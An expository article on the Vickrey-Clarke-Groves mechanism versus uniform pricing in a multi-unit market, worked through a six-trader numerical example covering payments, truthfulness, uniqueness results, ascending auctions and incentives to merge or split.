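# VCG Payments and Uniform Prices in Multi-Unit Trade

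## A market for identical units with private values and costs

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism decides who trades, and what they pay or receive, when traders have information that the market organiser lacks. Each trader reports what the units are worth to them or what they cost to supply. The organiser chooses the trades with the largest total gains according to those reports, then charges or pays each trader based on how their participation affects everyone else. Two traders can therefore face different prices for the same good. Many organised markets instead use the uniform-price rule, collecting bids and offers and applying a single price that balances supply and demand to every unit traded.

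Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns each collection of messages into an outcome (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007). VCG and uniform pricing both fit this definition. They can produce the same trades from the same messages, but they set payments differently.

### Values, costs and money

In this example, three buyers (A, B and C) and three sellers (D, E and F) can trade identical units of a good, such as tonnes of one grade of wheat. A buyer's marginal value is what one more unit is worth to that buyer. A seller's marginal cost is what it costs the seller to supply one more unit, either because the seller must produce it or because the seller has another use for it.

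| Trader | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Buyer B | 18 | 11 | – |
| Buyer C | 15 | 9 | – |
| Seller D | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Seller E | 6 | 12 | – |
| Seller F | 8 | 16 | – |

A would pay up to 20 for one unit, up to 17 more for a second and up to 14 more for a third, so three units are worth 51 to A. Giving up three units costs D 21 in total. A dash means that the buyer has no use for a further unit or the seller has none to offer.

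Values fall along each buyer's row and costs rise along each seller's. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the 1961 paper by Vickrey from which VCG descends, makes the same assumption. This assumption allows the market-maker, who runs the market and handles the money, to rank units one at a time. If A's second unit were worth more than the first, A could be assigned the second without the first, which makes no sense.

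The values and costs are also private, meaning that only A knows A's numbers and that A would not revise them on learning B's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) contrasts this with companies bidding for the right to drill for oil. Each company has run its own geological tests and would probably change its estimate of what the oil is worth if it saw a rival's results.

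Another assumption is that a trader's profit is the value of the units received minus the payment, or the payment received minus the cost of the units given up. Economists call such preferences quasilinear, and they remain standard in recent work such as Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2022), *When Walras meets Vickrey*. The assumption means that A's third unit is worth 14 whether A paid a lot or a little for the first two. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, give an example of what it leaves out. A person would pay $22 to move from a third choice to a second, and $32 to move from the second to the first. But someone who has already spent the $22 is poorer and may then offer only $28 for the next step, so the whole move is worth $50 rather than $54. This hardly matters when the sums are small relative to a trader's wealth. When they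 are large, A's values would depend on what A had already paid, so a fixed row of numbers could not represent them.

### The best set of trades and the prices that support it

When preferences are measured in money, the gains from trade measure how well the market does. They equal the total value of the units bought minus the total cost of the units sold. Payments cancel because what one person pays, another receives. The efficient allocation is the set of trades with the largest gains. It can be found by ranking values from highest to lowest and costs from lowest to highest, then pairing them in order for as long as the value exceeds the cost.

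| Rank | Value (buyer) | Cost (seller) | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (A) | 4 (D) | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 (B) | 6 (E) | 12 | 28 |
| 3 | 17 (A) | 7 (D) | 10 | 38 |
| 4 | 15 (C) | 8 (F) | 7 | 45 |
| 5 | 14 (A) | 10 (D) | 4 | 49 |
| 6 | 11 (B) | 12 (E) | −1 | 48 |
| 7 | 9 (C) | 16 (F) | −7 | 41 |

Five units should change hands. A buys three, B one and C one; D sells three, E one and F one. The units are worth 84 to the buyers and cost the sellers 35, for gains of 49. No other plan does better, because these are the five highest values and the five lowest costs. A sixth unit would cost 12 and be worth 11, and trading only four would lose the gain of 4 from the fifth. The rows are only a way of counting, so A's first unit need not come from D.

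A clearing price is a price at which the quantity demanded equals the quantity supplied. Delacrétaz and colleagues, like much of the literature, call it a Walrasian price. At 13 the buyers want five units, but the sellers offer six, because E would sell a second unit that costs 12. At 10.50 the buyers want six, because B now wants a second unit, and the sellers offer five. Any price from 11 to 12 clears the market at five units. (At exactly 11 B is indifferent to buying the second unit, and at exactly 12 E is indifferent to selling one, so the market clears at those prices if they don't trade those units.) Indivisible units usually produce a range of clearing prices, whereas smooth demand and supply curves would cross at a point.

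A clearing price also produces the efficient allocation if traders respond to it honestly. Every unit that trades is worth at least the price to its buyer and costs its seller no more than the price. Any further unit would be worth no more than the price to a buyer and would cost a seller at least the price, so trading it could not add to the total gain. The choice of price within the interval affects only how buyers and sellers divide the total gain of 49. At a price of 11, buyers gain 29 in total and sellers gain 20, while at 12, buyers gain 24 and sellers gain 25.

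### A market-maker who knows only the reports

The numbers in the first table are private to the traders, so the market-maker has only what they choose to report. Its job would be easy if it could see the table.

Suppose everyone trades at the midpoint of the clearing interval. With honest reports the price is 11.50, and E, who sells one unit at a cost of 6, makes 5.50. If E reports a cost of 14 for its second unit instead of the true 12, the same five units trade, but every price from 11 to 14 now appears to clear the market. The midpoint rises to 12.50, and E makes 6.50 by misreporting only the cost of a unit it does not sell. B, a buyer, can also gain by reporting a value of 9 for its second unit instead of 11, which changes the interval to 10 to 12 and saves B 0.50.

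These lies only move money around, but a lie about a unit that should trade can reduce the total gains. If A values its third unit at 14 but reports 9 to lower the price, the rule gives the fifth unit to B, who values it at 11, and the gains fall from 49 to 46. The price drops to 10.50 and A makes 16 on two units. If everyone else was honest, A would have made 16.50 by telling the truth. But if E had already inflated its second cost to 14, A would have made only 13.50 by telling the truth, so A does better by lying. A's best report therefore depends on what it expects E to report.

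In a market with thousands of traders, one trader's report would seldom move the price enough to matter. Vickrey was interested in markets where buyers or sellers are too few to ignore their effect on the price, yet too many, too naive or too isolated to collude. He expected such a market to trade less than the optimal quantity, even if the two sides' bargaining power happened to cancel out and leave the price at its competitive level.

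A rule is truthful if reporting one's real values or costs is a best choice whatever the others report, making it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The simplest example is Vickrey's second-price auction for a single item, in which the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose A, B and C value one unit at 20, 18 and 15 and bid those amounts. A wins and pays 18. A would still pay 18 after bidding 19 or 25, but would lose the unit, and a profit of 2, by bidding 17. B could win by bidding 21, but would then pay 20 for something worth 18. Since nobody can gain from a false bid, bidders don't need to study the competition, and Vickrey counted this saving of effort among the method's main advantages. Under a weaker standard, honesty has to be a best choice only when everyone else is honest, so a trader may do better by lying if someone else lies.

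A mechanism satisfies voluntary participation if no trader ends up worse off than by staying out. At a price of 11.50, everyone in the small market meets this condition, and the smallest profits are the 3.50 that C and F each make. The condition holds "ex post" if it is met whatever the other traders' values and costs are. It holds "interim" if it is met on average, given what a trader knows about his or her own values. If the market-maker charged C an entry fee of 4, C would lose 0.50 in this market, so the fee would violate the ex post condition. C might still be willing to pay it if C's average profit before the fee, over all the markets C thought possible, were more than 4.

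The last condition concerns the market-maker's budget. A uniform price balances it automatically. At 11.50 a unit, buyers pay 57.50 for five units and sellers receive the same amount. If the market-maker instead charged buyers 11 a unit and paid sellers 12, its payments would exceed its receipts by 5, and someone outside the market would have to cover this budget deficit.

### From counterspeculation to VCG

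The first proposal for dealing with traders who move the price was for the government to fix a price they could not influence. The economist Abba Lerner made this proposal in *The Economics of Control* (1944) and called it "counterspeculation". Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, explained it as a government guarantee to buy without limit at a fixed price from sellers who would otherwise be monopolists, or to sell without limit at a fixed price to buyers who would otherwise use their size to push prices down. In the small market, an agency would announce a price of 11.50 and offer to buy or sell any quantity at that price. E's claims about its second unit would then no longer affect what E received. If the agency had picked a competitive price, it could resell what it bought without loss.

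Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, doubted that counterspeculation would work. If producers can hold the price above the competitive level, he asked, would the government have to buy at their high price to sell at the low one, and would consumers then want more than it could obtain? State production might fill the gap, but then that production, rather than counterspeculation, would be restraining the monopoly. Friedman gave a partial answer in a footnote: the government would also have to make its guaranteed price the legal ceiling for private sales, so that producers could not sell privately for more. He was more doubtful about information, since Lerner had argued that no central office could know enough to run an economy, yet was confident that a "Board of Counterspeculation" could estimate competitive prices.

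Vickrey imagined a public marketing agency that handles every unit of the good traded. The agency could try to set the competitive price, but it would have to get most of the information it needed from the buyers and sellers, who would understate their demand and supply, or trade less, to move the price in their favor. In a market that never changed, an agency might learn to resist this pressure. If the competitive price keeps shifting, the agency would have to track it while convincing traders that nothing they did would influence the next price. Pegging the price for long periods would not solve the problem, since even a small error would invite speculation against the peg.

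He concluded that the agency needed honest reports of the traders' marginal values and marginal costs, at least over the range of prices where the market might clear. He then found payments, different for each trader, that would make honest reporting the most profitable choice, but he judged them too expensive to fund publicly and spent the rest of the paper on auctions. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe his work as the first serious attempt by an economist to analyse the details of market rules and design better ones. They add that other economists largely ignored it for ten years.

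Two people then reached similar ideas, and according to Tideman and Tullock neither knew of the other's work or of Vickrey's. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) deals with goods that everyone shares, such as a park. Each user has an incentive to understate what the good is worth and let the others pay. Clarke first assigns every user a share of the cost. If a user's reported demand then changes the amount provided, that user pays, for each extra unit, the cost of the unit minus the total that the other users say they would give for it. Users cannot lower this charge by understating their own demand, because it depends on other people's reports.

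Tideman and Tullock illustrated the principle with a vote among three people. Two of them would pay $30 and $40 to have one option, and the third would pay $60 to have the other. The first option wins by $70 to $60. Without the $30 voter it would have lost by $40 to $60, so that voter pays $20, the net loss the vote imposes on the other two. By the same reasoning, the $40 voter pays $30. The losing voter did not change the outcome and pays nothing.

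Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a company whose head must divide a scarce resource among divisions. Each manager knows his own division's prospects and may gain by exaggerating them. The theory of teams, developed by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, assumed that members with different information shared one goal. Groves asked how to pay people so that they would behave as if they did. Under his scheme, each manager keeps his division's profit and also receives what the head expects all the other divisions to earn, based on their reports, minus a fixed sum. Each manager then does best when the whole company does best, so the head needs no independent check on the reports. Groves noted that these payments can be interpreted as prices for the resource. In general, both the prices and the formulas that produce them differ between divisions, which he compared to a monopolist charging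 different customers different prices.

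## How VCG sets each buyer's and seller's payment

VCG applies Groves's scheme for company divisions to a market. Each trader's payment depends on how well the other traders do with that trader in the market and how well they could do without that trader.

### The formula and the six transfers

The market-maker collects the reports, chooses the efficient allocation and then works out two numbers for each trader. The first is the largest gains from trade the others could make if this trader stayed away. The second is the others' total in the chosen allocation, which is the value of the units they receive minus the cost of the units they supply, ignoring all payments. The VCG transfer is the difference:

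payment = (others' best total without the trader) − (others' total in the chosen allocation)

A negative payment is a receipt. Delacrétaz and colleagues write the transfer as a sum received, so their signs are the other way round.

Without A, the buyers' highest values are 18, 15, 11 and 9, and the four cheapest units cost 4, 6, 7 and 8, so the others could gain 28. In the chosen allocation, B and C get units worth 33 and the sellers bear costs of 35. The others' total is therefore −2, which is negative because the sellers' costs cover all five units, including the three that go to A. A pays the difference, 28 − (−2) = 30.

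Without seller D, only E and F have anything to sell, and their units cost 6, 8, 12 and 16. The three cheapest would sell to buyers who value them at 20, 18 and 17, for a total gain of 29. In the chosen allocation, the buyers value their units at 84 in total and E and F have costs of 14, so the total gain for everyone except D is 70. D's payment is 29 − 70 = −41, so D receives 41.

| Trader | Trade | Others' best total without the trader | Others' total in the chosen allocation | VCG transfer | Profit |
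|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | buys 3 | 28 | −2 | pays 30 | 21 |
| B | buys 1 | 41 | 31 | pays 10 | 8 |
| C | buys 1 | 45 | 34 | pays 11 | 4 |
| D | sells 3 | 29 | 70 | receives 41 | 20 |
| E | sells 1 | 41 | 55 | receives 14 | 8 |
| F | sells 1 | 45 | 57 | receives 12 | 4 |

B and C each buy one unit but pay different prices, and the sellers receive 16 more than the buyers pay. The next section explains why the two prices differ.

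The last column equals each trader's marginal contribution, which is the gains from trade with the trader present minus the gains without it. A's three units are worth 51 and A pays 30, so it keeps 21, which equals 49 − 28. The two always match because a trader's profit is its own value plus the others' total, minus what the others could have made without it, and the first two terms add up to the full gains of 49. A seventh trader who valued a unit at only 3 would pay nothing and change nothing for anyone else.

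When a seller doesn't participate, its units leave the market too. Delacrétaz and colleagues build this into their definition by giving every trader a starting stock of goods and counting unsold units at their owner's value. Their method gives the same answer for D. With D's three units on the market, the other five traders hold seven units worth 112 to them. Without D, they would hold four units worth 71, a difference of 41.

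### Clarke's choice within Groves's family

VCG is one member of a family of payment rules named after Groves. In the general form, as Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, state it, a trader pays

payment = h − (others' total in the chosen allocation)

where h can be any amount that depends only on the other traders' reports. It can differ from one trader to the next. Subtracting the others' total is what makes honesty pay, and h only sets how much money the trader ends up with.

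If h were zero for everyone, A would pay 2 for its three units, D would receive 70 for its three, and B would receive its unit plus 31. Every trader would make a profit of 49, equal to the total gains from trade. The six profits would total 294, so the market-maker would have to supply the 245 that the gains from trade don't cover.

Clarke sets h to the best total the others could reach without the trader. Across the six traders these terms add up to 229, which cuts the bill from 245 to 16. Clarke originally wrote the rule slightly differently. Each participant paid a charge for changing the amount of a public good, plus a fixed charge based on the amount society would provide if that participant reported no demand. In a wheat market, a buyer who reports no demand gets no wheat, so the fixed charge is zero and the buyer pays only the first charge.

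Brown University's lecture notes, *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism*, derive Clarke's term from the requirements that nobody should lose by taking part and nobody should earn money just for showing up. Other choices of h violate one of these. A fee of 5 on top of every payment would leave C and F worse off for taking part, since they gain only 4 each. If the market-maker paid everyone 5 instead, people with no interest in the good would turn up to collect.

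### The same payments, one unit at a time

Vickrey derived these payments differently. Under his rule, the price a seller receives for the rth unit is the one that would have cleared the market if that seller had supplied only r units and everyone else had behaved competitively. Buyers' payments follow the same rule.

If A would take only one unit, the market would clear at four units and at any price from 9 to 10. If A would take two, the range would be 10 to 11, and with three it is again 11 to 12. A pays the lowest price in each range, so its units cost 9, 10 and 11, or 30 in total. If D would sell only one unit, the range would be 14 to 15. With two it would be 12 to 14, and with three it is 11 to 12. D receives the highest price in each range, so it gets 15, 14 and 12, or 41 in total. Vickrey drew smooth curves that cross at a single price, so he did not have to choose an end of the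 range. With indivisible units the choice matters, and the way the other traders adjust to each unit determines which end to use.

| Unit | Others' best total before | Others' best total after | Price of the unit | How the others adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 28 | 19 | 9 | C gives up its second unit |
| A's second | 19 | 9 | 10 | D supplies a third unit |
| A's third | 9 | −2 | 11 | B gives up its second unit |
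| D's first | 29 | 44 | 15 | C gets its first unit |
| D's second | 44 | 58 | 14 | A gets its third unit |
| D's third | 58 | 70 | 12 | E keeps its second unit |

Each price is the amount the unit takes from the other traders' total or adds to it. The three steps for A change that total from 28 to −2. The formula uses the same two numbers, so the two methods must agree.

The remaining buyers and sellers trade one unit each. Without B's bid of 11 for a second unit, the market would clear at 10 to 12, so B pays 10. Removing C's second bid, 9, leaves the range at 11 to 12, so C pays 11. Without E's offer of a second unit at 12, the range would be 11 to 14, so E receives 14. F's second unit is too expensive to affect the range, so F receives 12.

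Vickrey showed the payments as areas in a diagram. Subtracting the other sellers' supply from total demand at each price gives a curve showing what the rest of the market would pay for each successive unit from one seller. For D this curve has steps at 15, 14, 12 and 11, and D's payment is the area under the first three. The matching curve for A shows what the rest of the market would need to be paid for each unit it gives up. It has steps at 9, 10, 11 and 12, and A pays the area under the first three. Vickrey compared a seller's payment to the revenue of a perfectly discriminating monopolist, who can charge the most the market would pay for each unit.

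In a VCG auction where one seller offers a fixed number of units, a bidder who wins K units pays the sum of the K highest rejected bids made by other bidders. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a bidder wins two units, and its competitors' highest rejected bids are 12 and 11, so it pays 23. Those two bids would have won if this bidder had not taken part.

The rule also applies to the small market if we treat a seller's cost as a bid to keep its own unit. The sellers start with seven units, and there are fourteen bids for them. The seven highest are 20, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14 and 12, so E and F each keep one unit and the buyers get five. The rejected bids are 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4. A wins three units and pays 11 + 10 + 9. C pays 11. B pays 10, because the rejected bid of 11 is its own. The rule is reversed for sellers, so a seller of K units receives the K lowest accepted bids made by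 others. D gets 12 + 14 + 15, F gets 12, and E gets 14 because the accepted bid of 12 is its own.

### Why an honest report is the best report

The proof that VCG is truthful takes four steps. Here it is for A, though it works for any trader.

1. Fix the reports of the other five traders, whether or not they are honest. The amount they could make without A is now fixed as well. With honest reports it is 28, and nothing A reports can change it.
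2. For any allocation the market-maker might choose, A's profit is the true value of A's units, plus the others' reported total, minus that fixed amount.
3. A therefore wants the allocation with the largest sum of A's true value and the others' reported total.
4. The market-maker picks the allocation with the largest sum of A's reported value and the others' reported total. If A reports honestly, this is exactly the sum that A wants to be as large as possible. A false report can only lead to the same allocation or to one that is no better for A.

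The argument does not depend on the particular form of h, so every member of the Groves family is truthful. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits the first general proof to Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb in 1975, and notes that Clarke had already covered the case where a single number describes each person's preferences.

At the midpoint price, A could gain by reporting 9 for its third unit if E had already inflated its second cost. Under VCG, A loses its third unit if it tells the same lie. It pays 9 + 10 = 19 for two units worth 37 and makes a profit of 18, instead of the 21 it would make by reporting truthfully. The market's total gains also fall by 3, so A bears the full loss from its lie. Both of A's profits are the same whether or not E inflates its cost.

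Vickrey argued the point for sellers by considering what happens when they overstate or understate their costs. A seller who overstates its costs may sell less, and then it loses more in payment than it saves in cost. If D claims that its third unit costs 13 instead of 10, the market-maker replaces it with E's second unit, which costs 12. D saves the 10 its third unit would have cost but loses a payment of 12. A seller who understates its costs may have to supply a unit for less than it costs. If E claims that its second unit costs 9 instead of 12, a sixth unit trades, and E receives 11 for a unit that costs it 12.

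The remaining possibility is a lie that leaves the trades as they are. If E claims a cost of 14 for its second unit, the same five units trade and E still receives 14 for its first. But D receives 14 instead of 12 for its third unit, and so does F for its only unit. The lie therefore raises the other sellers' payments by 4 in total without changing E's.

Truthfulness therefore means that E can never gain from a lie, though a lie may not reduce E's profit. Vickrey saw that traders who were confident of roughly where the price would fall might share an interest in misreporting the parts of their schedules outside that range. Sellers would overstate costs above the expected price and buyers would understate values below it, and each would benefit the others on its side. He thought that uncertainty about the price would limit this, since a seller who guesses wrong loses a profitable sale. If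 demand were high enough for E's second unit to earn 13, E would miss a profit of 1 by having claimed a cost of 14.

### Why no other payment rule will do

VCG is expensive for the market-maker, but under fairly weak conditions no other truthful rule that picks the efficient allocation costs less.

C's single unit shows why. Given the other traders' reports, the efficient allocation gives C a unit if C values it at more than 11, and otherwise gives that unit to B. C must pay the same price whether it reports 13 or 15, since it gets one unit either way and would otherwise choose whichever report gave the lower price. If that price were 10 and C valued the unit at 10.50, C would claim 12, get the unit and gain 0.50, and B would lose a unit worth 11 to it. If the price were 12 and C valued the unit at 11.50, C would lose 0.50 by reporting honestly, so it would claim 10 and go without the unit.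 Only a price of 11 makes honest reporting C's best choice whatever its value.

The same reasoning determines A's payment. In the efficient allocation, A gets a third unit if it values that unit above 11, but not if it values it below 11. So three units must cost A 11 more than two. Likewise, two must cost 10 more than one, and one must cost 9 more than none. If A pays nothing when it buys nothing, three units cost 30. The seller D must earn 15, 14 and 12 for its first, second and third units.

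Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved a general version in the 1970s. They showed that Groves payments are the only payments that keep traders truthful when the allocation is efficient, provided that traders could have any continuous value function. A value function lists what every possible quantity or package is worth to a trader. Their proof relied on allowing every continuous value function, so it seemed that a market-maker who could rule some out might have other payment rules to choose from. For instance, the market-maker might know that each buyer's marginal values fall from one unit to the next.

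Holmström showed that such knowledge usually doesn't help. His theorem requires only that the set of possible value functions be "smoothly connected", meaning that any function in the set can turn gradually into any other without leaving the set, and that the values change at a well-defined and limited rate along the way. Every convex set, which is a set that contains all mixtures of any two of its members, meets this requirement. Falling marginal values form a convex set. For example, the rows 20, 17, 14 and 16, 10, 2 both fall, and so does their average, 18, 13.50, 8.

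Holmström's theorem does not determine h, the part of a trader's payment that doesn't depend on their own report. Ausubel and Milgrom show that VCG is the only truthful and efficient rule if two more conditions hold. The set of possible valuations must include one that is zero for every bundle, and traders who win nothing must neither pay nor receive anything.

The proof follows a trader's profit along a path from the zero function to the trader's real values. If honesty is always the best choice, a small change in the trader's values changes the profit only by making the units it already gets worth more or less. A switch to a different quantity adds nothing at the moment it happens, because the trader is then indifferent between the two. Writing t for the distance travelled along the path, from 0 to 1, and x(t) for the units the efficient allocation assigns at that point, this gives

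profit at t = 1, minus profit at t = 0, equals the integral from 0 to 1 of the rate at which the value of x(t) is rising

Efficiency fixes x(t) at every point, so the right-hand side is the same for every truthful and efficient rule. The profit at t = 0 is zero, because a trader who values nothing wins nothing and pays nothing. So the profit at t = 1, and therefore the payment, is the same under every such rule.

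We can find C's payment by multiplying its values, 15 and 9, by a factor t that rises from 0 to 1. C gets nothing until its first value reaches 11, at t = 11/15. From then on it gets one unit, and its profit rises with the unit's value at a rate of 15, reaching 15 × (1 − 11/15) = 4 at t = 1. Since the unit is worth 15 to C, it pays 11.

Delacrétaz and colleagues adapt the result to markets where traders may buy or sell, requiring voluntary participation instead of a rule about losers. In their model, whatever the others report, each trader might have values at which it does not trade. Any charge on top of the VCG payment would leave such a trader worse off than staying away. VCG therefore leaves the market-maker with the most money of all truthful and efficient mechanisms in which nobody loses by taking part.

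The theorem can fail if the possible values have gaps. Suppose everyone knows that C values its first unit at either 5 or 15 and has no use for a second. C should get the unit only if its value is 15, and any price from 5 to 15 would give it no reason to lie. The market-maker could then charge 15 instead of 11. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the efficient mechanism that raises the most money when values have such gaps. It uses a more general form of the Groves payments, in which the price depends more closely on the efficient allocation. Holmström gave a counterexample in which the possible values form an unbroken range, but one person's value has a kink at exactly the decision the rule selects. An extra payment that depends on that person's own report can then be added without giving them a reason to lie.

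Holmström thought cases like these had little practical importance. He regarded his theorem as a negative result, because Groves payments need not add up to zero and his proof had ruled out the alternatives.

A weaker standard of honesty doesn't give the market-maker much more freedom over payments either. Suppose traders draw their values independently and honesty has to be best only on average, given that everyone else is honest. Under the same conditions on value functions and losing bidders, Ausubel and Milgrom show that each bidder's expected payment in any efficient mechanism is still the VCG payment, so the market-maker could collect a different amount on a given day but not on average.

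### Reaching the same payments with a rising price

Under VCG, traders submit their full schedules in sealed bids. Ausubel (2004), in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, describes an open auction that leads to the same payments. The auctioneer announces a rising price, and bidders state the quantity they want at each price, which they can lower but not increase. Whenever a bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are available, the bidder is certain to win the difference. Ausubel calls these units "clinched", and the bidder buys them immediately at the current price. The auction continues until demand no longer exceeds supply.

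Ausubel's auction sells a fixed number of units, but the same rule works in the small market if we treat the sellers' costs as a supply schedule.

| Price | Units on offer | What changes | Clinched at this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| just under 9 | 4 | A wants 3 units, B 2 and C 2 | none |
| 9 | 4 | C drops its second unit | A's first |
| 10 | 5 | D offers a third unit | A's second, B's only unit |
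| 11 | 5 | B drops its second unit | A's third, C's only unit |

When the price rises to 9, B and C together want three units and four are on offer, so A clinches one, meaning that A is sure to get it and buys it at 9. At 11 the buyers want five units and the sellers offer five, so the auction ends. A has paid 9, 10 and 11 for three units, B has paid 10 for one and C has paid 11 for one, the same as under VCG. An auction in which the price starts high and falls gives the sellers their VCG payments in the same way, and D clinches sales at 15, 14 and 12.

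Ausubel's example has five identical radio licenses and is loosely based on an early US spectrum auction. One bidder clinches three of them at $65 million, $75 million and $85 million, so a budget of $225 million is enough. In a sealed-bid Vickrey auction, this bidder would probably have hesitated to report values that it could not afford to pay, and with a budget between $225 million and $255 million it could have failed to win the third license.

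The open format also protects the winners' privacy. In the small market, A has to reveal only that it wants three units at 11, not that the first is worth 20 to it. Ausubel gives the example of a license worth $1 billion to the winner and $100 million to the next bidder. A sealed-bid sale at the second price would expose the gap, which could embarrass the government and weaken the winner's position in negotiations with equipment suppliers.

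The incentive to be honest is somewhat weaker than in the sealed-bid version, because bidders may be able to react to each other. In Ausubel's example, a rival follows the odd strategy of asking for the same quantity until you reduce yours and then dropping out, so you could profit by cutting your demand early. Honest bidding is always a best choice if bidders learn only whether the auction is still running. If they can see more, Ausubel claimed only that honesty is best as long as everyone else is honest, whatever their values turn out to be. Okamoto (2018), in a comment with the same title, found a counterexample to this claim and modified the auction so that the claim holds.

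## Why payments differ from trader to trader

B and C each buy one unit, but B pays 10 and C pays 11. E and F each sell one unit, but E receives 14 and F receives 12. To find the cause, we can keep the bids the same and change which trader owns each one.

### One trader for every bid

Suppose each of the fourteen values and costs in the small market belonged to a separate person who wanted, or had, a single unit. A's row would become three buyers with values of 20, 17 and 14, D's would become three sellers with costs of 4, 7 and 10, and so on. The same five units would trade, but every buyer who got a unit would pay 11 and every seller who sold one would receive 12.

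If the buyer who values a unit at 14 stayed away, the market-maker could give the unit to the person who values it at 11 or leave it with the seller whose cost is 10. The first option is worth more, so the buyer pays 11. The buyer who values a unit at 20 also pays 11, because the next-best use of the unit is the same. If the seller whose cost is 4 stayed away, the market-maker would be one unit short. It could buy a replacement that costs 12 or turn away the buyer who values a unit at 14. The replacement is cheaper, so the seller receives 12.

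When units are identical and each trader buys or sells at most one, payments differ only between buyers and sellers. The two prices are the lowest and highest market-clearing prices, as Delacrétaz and colleagues prove for all markets of this kind. Every other difference arises because some traders make several bids.

| Trader | Units | Transfer if every bid had its own trader | Actual VCG transfer | Gain from owning several bids |
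|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | buys 3 | pays 33 | pays 30 | 3 |
| B | buys 1 | pays 11 | pays 10 | 1 |
| C | buys 1 | pays 11 | pays 11 | 0 |
| D | sells 3 | receives 36 | receives 41 | 5 |
| E | sells 1 | receives 12 | receives 14 | 2 |
| F | sells 1 | receives 12 | receives 12 | 0 |

### A trader's own losing bid

The highest rejected bid in the market, 11, is B's bid for a second unit. If C stayed away, B would get that second unit, so C's purchase deprives B of a unit it values at 11, and C pays 11. If B stayed away, its second bid would be absent too. The best alternative would then be for D not to supply the unit, which would save 10, because C values a second unit at only 9. B therefore pays 10.

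B's second bid raises the other buyers' payments without changing B's own. Without it, C would pay 10 instead of 11, and A would pay 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 instead of 30.

The same thing happens among the sellers, where E's unsold unit lowers F's payment but not E's own. Without F, E could supply its second unit at a cost of 12, so F receives 12. Without E, neither of E's units would be available, and the cheapest replacement would be F's second unit, at 16. A's third unit is worth only 14, so it would be better for A to go without it, and E receives 14.

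Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with a wider gap between payments. Two bidders compete for two identical items. Each bids 12 for one item, but the first bids 13 for the pair and the second bids 20. Each wins one item. The first pays 8 because the second would have gained 8 from winning both items instead of one. The second pays 1 because the first would have gained only 1.

### The advantage of size

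A gains in another way, since all its bids win. Three separate buyers would each pay 11, because each would free only one unit by staying away, and that unit would go to the best available use. A would free all three, so its payment also takes into account the next two uses, which are worth 10 and 9. Likewise, if D stayed away, three units would have to be replaced, each at a higher cost than the last.

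Straight-line demand and supply show how this advantage grows with size. Let s be the number of units by which everyone else adjusts when the price moves by 1, and let q be the number of units a buyer takes. The buyer's last unit costs the clearing price, the one before it costs 1/s less, and so on back to the first. For a large q the total discount is about

q² ÷ 2s

If s stays the same, doubling the quantity therefore doubles the discount per unit and quadruples the total discount. The formula also covers B's case, because s leaves out the buyer's own response to the price. If two buyers buy the same quantity, but one would take many more units at a slightly lower price, that buyer faces a less flexible market and gets a bigger discount.

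Vickrey thought this a serious objection. He wrote that even with an ideal source of public money to pay for the scheme, critics could say that it discriminates in favor of larger firms, which sell at a higher average price than their smaller competitors and buy at a lower one. This is true of some traders in the small market. A pays an average of 10 a unit against C's 11, and D receives an average of 13.67 against F's 12. But B, with one unit, pays the same as A's average, and E's 14 is higher than D's average. A trader can do well by buying or selling a lot, or by having a further bid that only just fails.

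The advantage depends on how large a trader is relative to the rest of the market. If there were two identical copies of every trader, A would pay 11 + 11 + 10 = 32 and D would receive 12 + 12 + 14 = 38. The one-unit buyers would all pay 11 and the one-unit sellers would all receive 12, because a rejected bid by one B would count against the other. With three copies of every trader, A would pay 33 and D would receive 36, so the price per unit would differ only between buyers and sellers.

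### Merging and splitting

Vickrey also saw that firms would have a reason to merge. Suppose B and C become one buyer with values of 18, 15, 11 and 9. The merged buyer still gets two units, and nobody else's trade or payment changes. But the bids of 11 and 9 are now its own, so neither can raise its payment. If the merged buyer stayed away, it would be best for D and F not to supply its two units, which would save 10 and 8. The merged buyer therefore pays 18, whereas B and C together paid 21. The market-maker bears the difference of 3.

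E and F would gain the same amount by merging. Without them, the buyers with values of 14 and 15 would also go unserved, so the merged seller would receive 29 instead of 26. If all three buyers merged, they would pay 35, the sellers' total cost for the units. If all three sellers merged, they would receive 84, the units' total value to the buyers.

A merger between a buyer and a seller can lower their total profit. If B and F merged, F's unit could go straight to B, and the pair would neither pay nor receive anything. Their joint profit would be 18 − 8 = 10, whereas as separate traders they make 8 and 4, a total of 12. Each makes the other more valuable to the market, and VCG rewards both for it. Buyers B and C, in contrast, compete with each other, so each reduces what the other contributes, and a merger removes that reduction.

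None of these mergers makes production cheaper or the good more useful. B and C would get the same discount without combining their businesses if they registered as one buyer and divided the units afterwards.

Splitting up has the opposite effect. If A registered as three buyers of one unit each, each would pay 11, and A would lose the lower prices on its earlier units. If B entered its two bids under different names, its losing bid would raise the price of its winning one from 10 to 11. D would receive 36 instead of 41.

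Ausubel and Milgrom prove a general result for an auction with one seller. With identical goods, bidding under several names never pays as long as no bidder's marginal values rise from one unit to the next. Together, the names must pay at least what it would cost the other bidders if the names took their units one after another. For A those costs are 9, 10 and 11, which add up to what A pays under one name. The seller's version appears in *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017), which deals with auctions where a single buyer invites offers. A seller who uses several names there earns no more than by making one honest offer. The proof relies on a condition called supermodularity, which means roughly that an extra offer saves the buyer less when there are already many others. (With goods sold in packages, false names can pay.)

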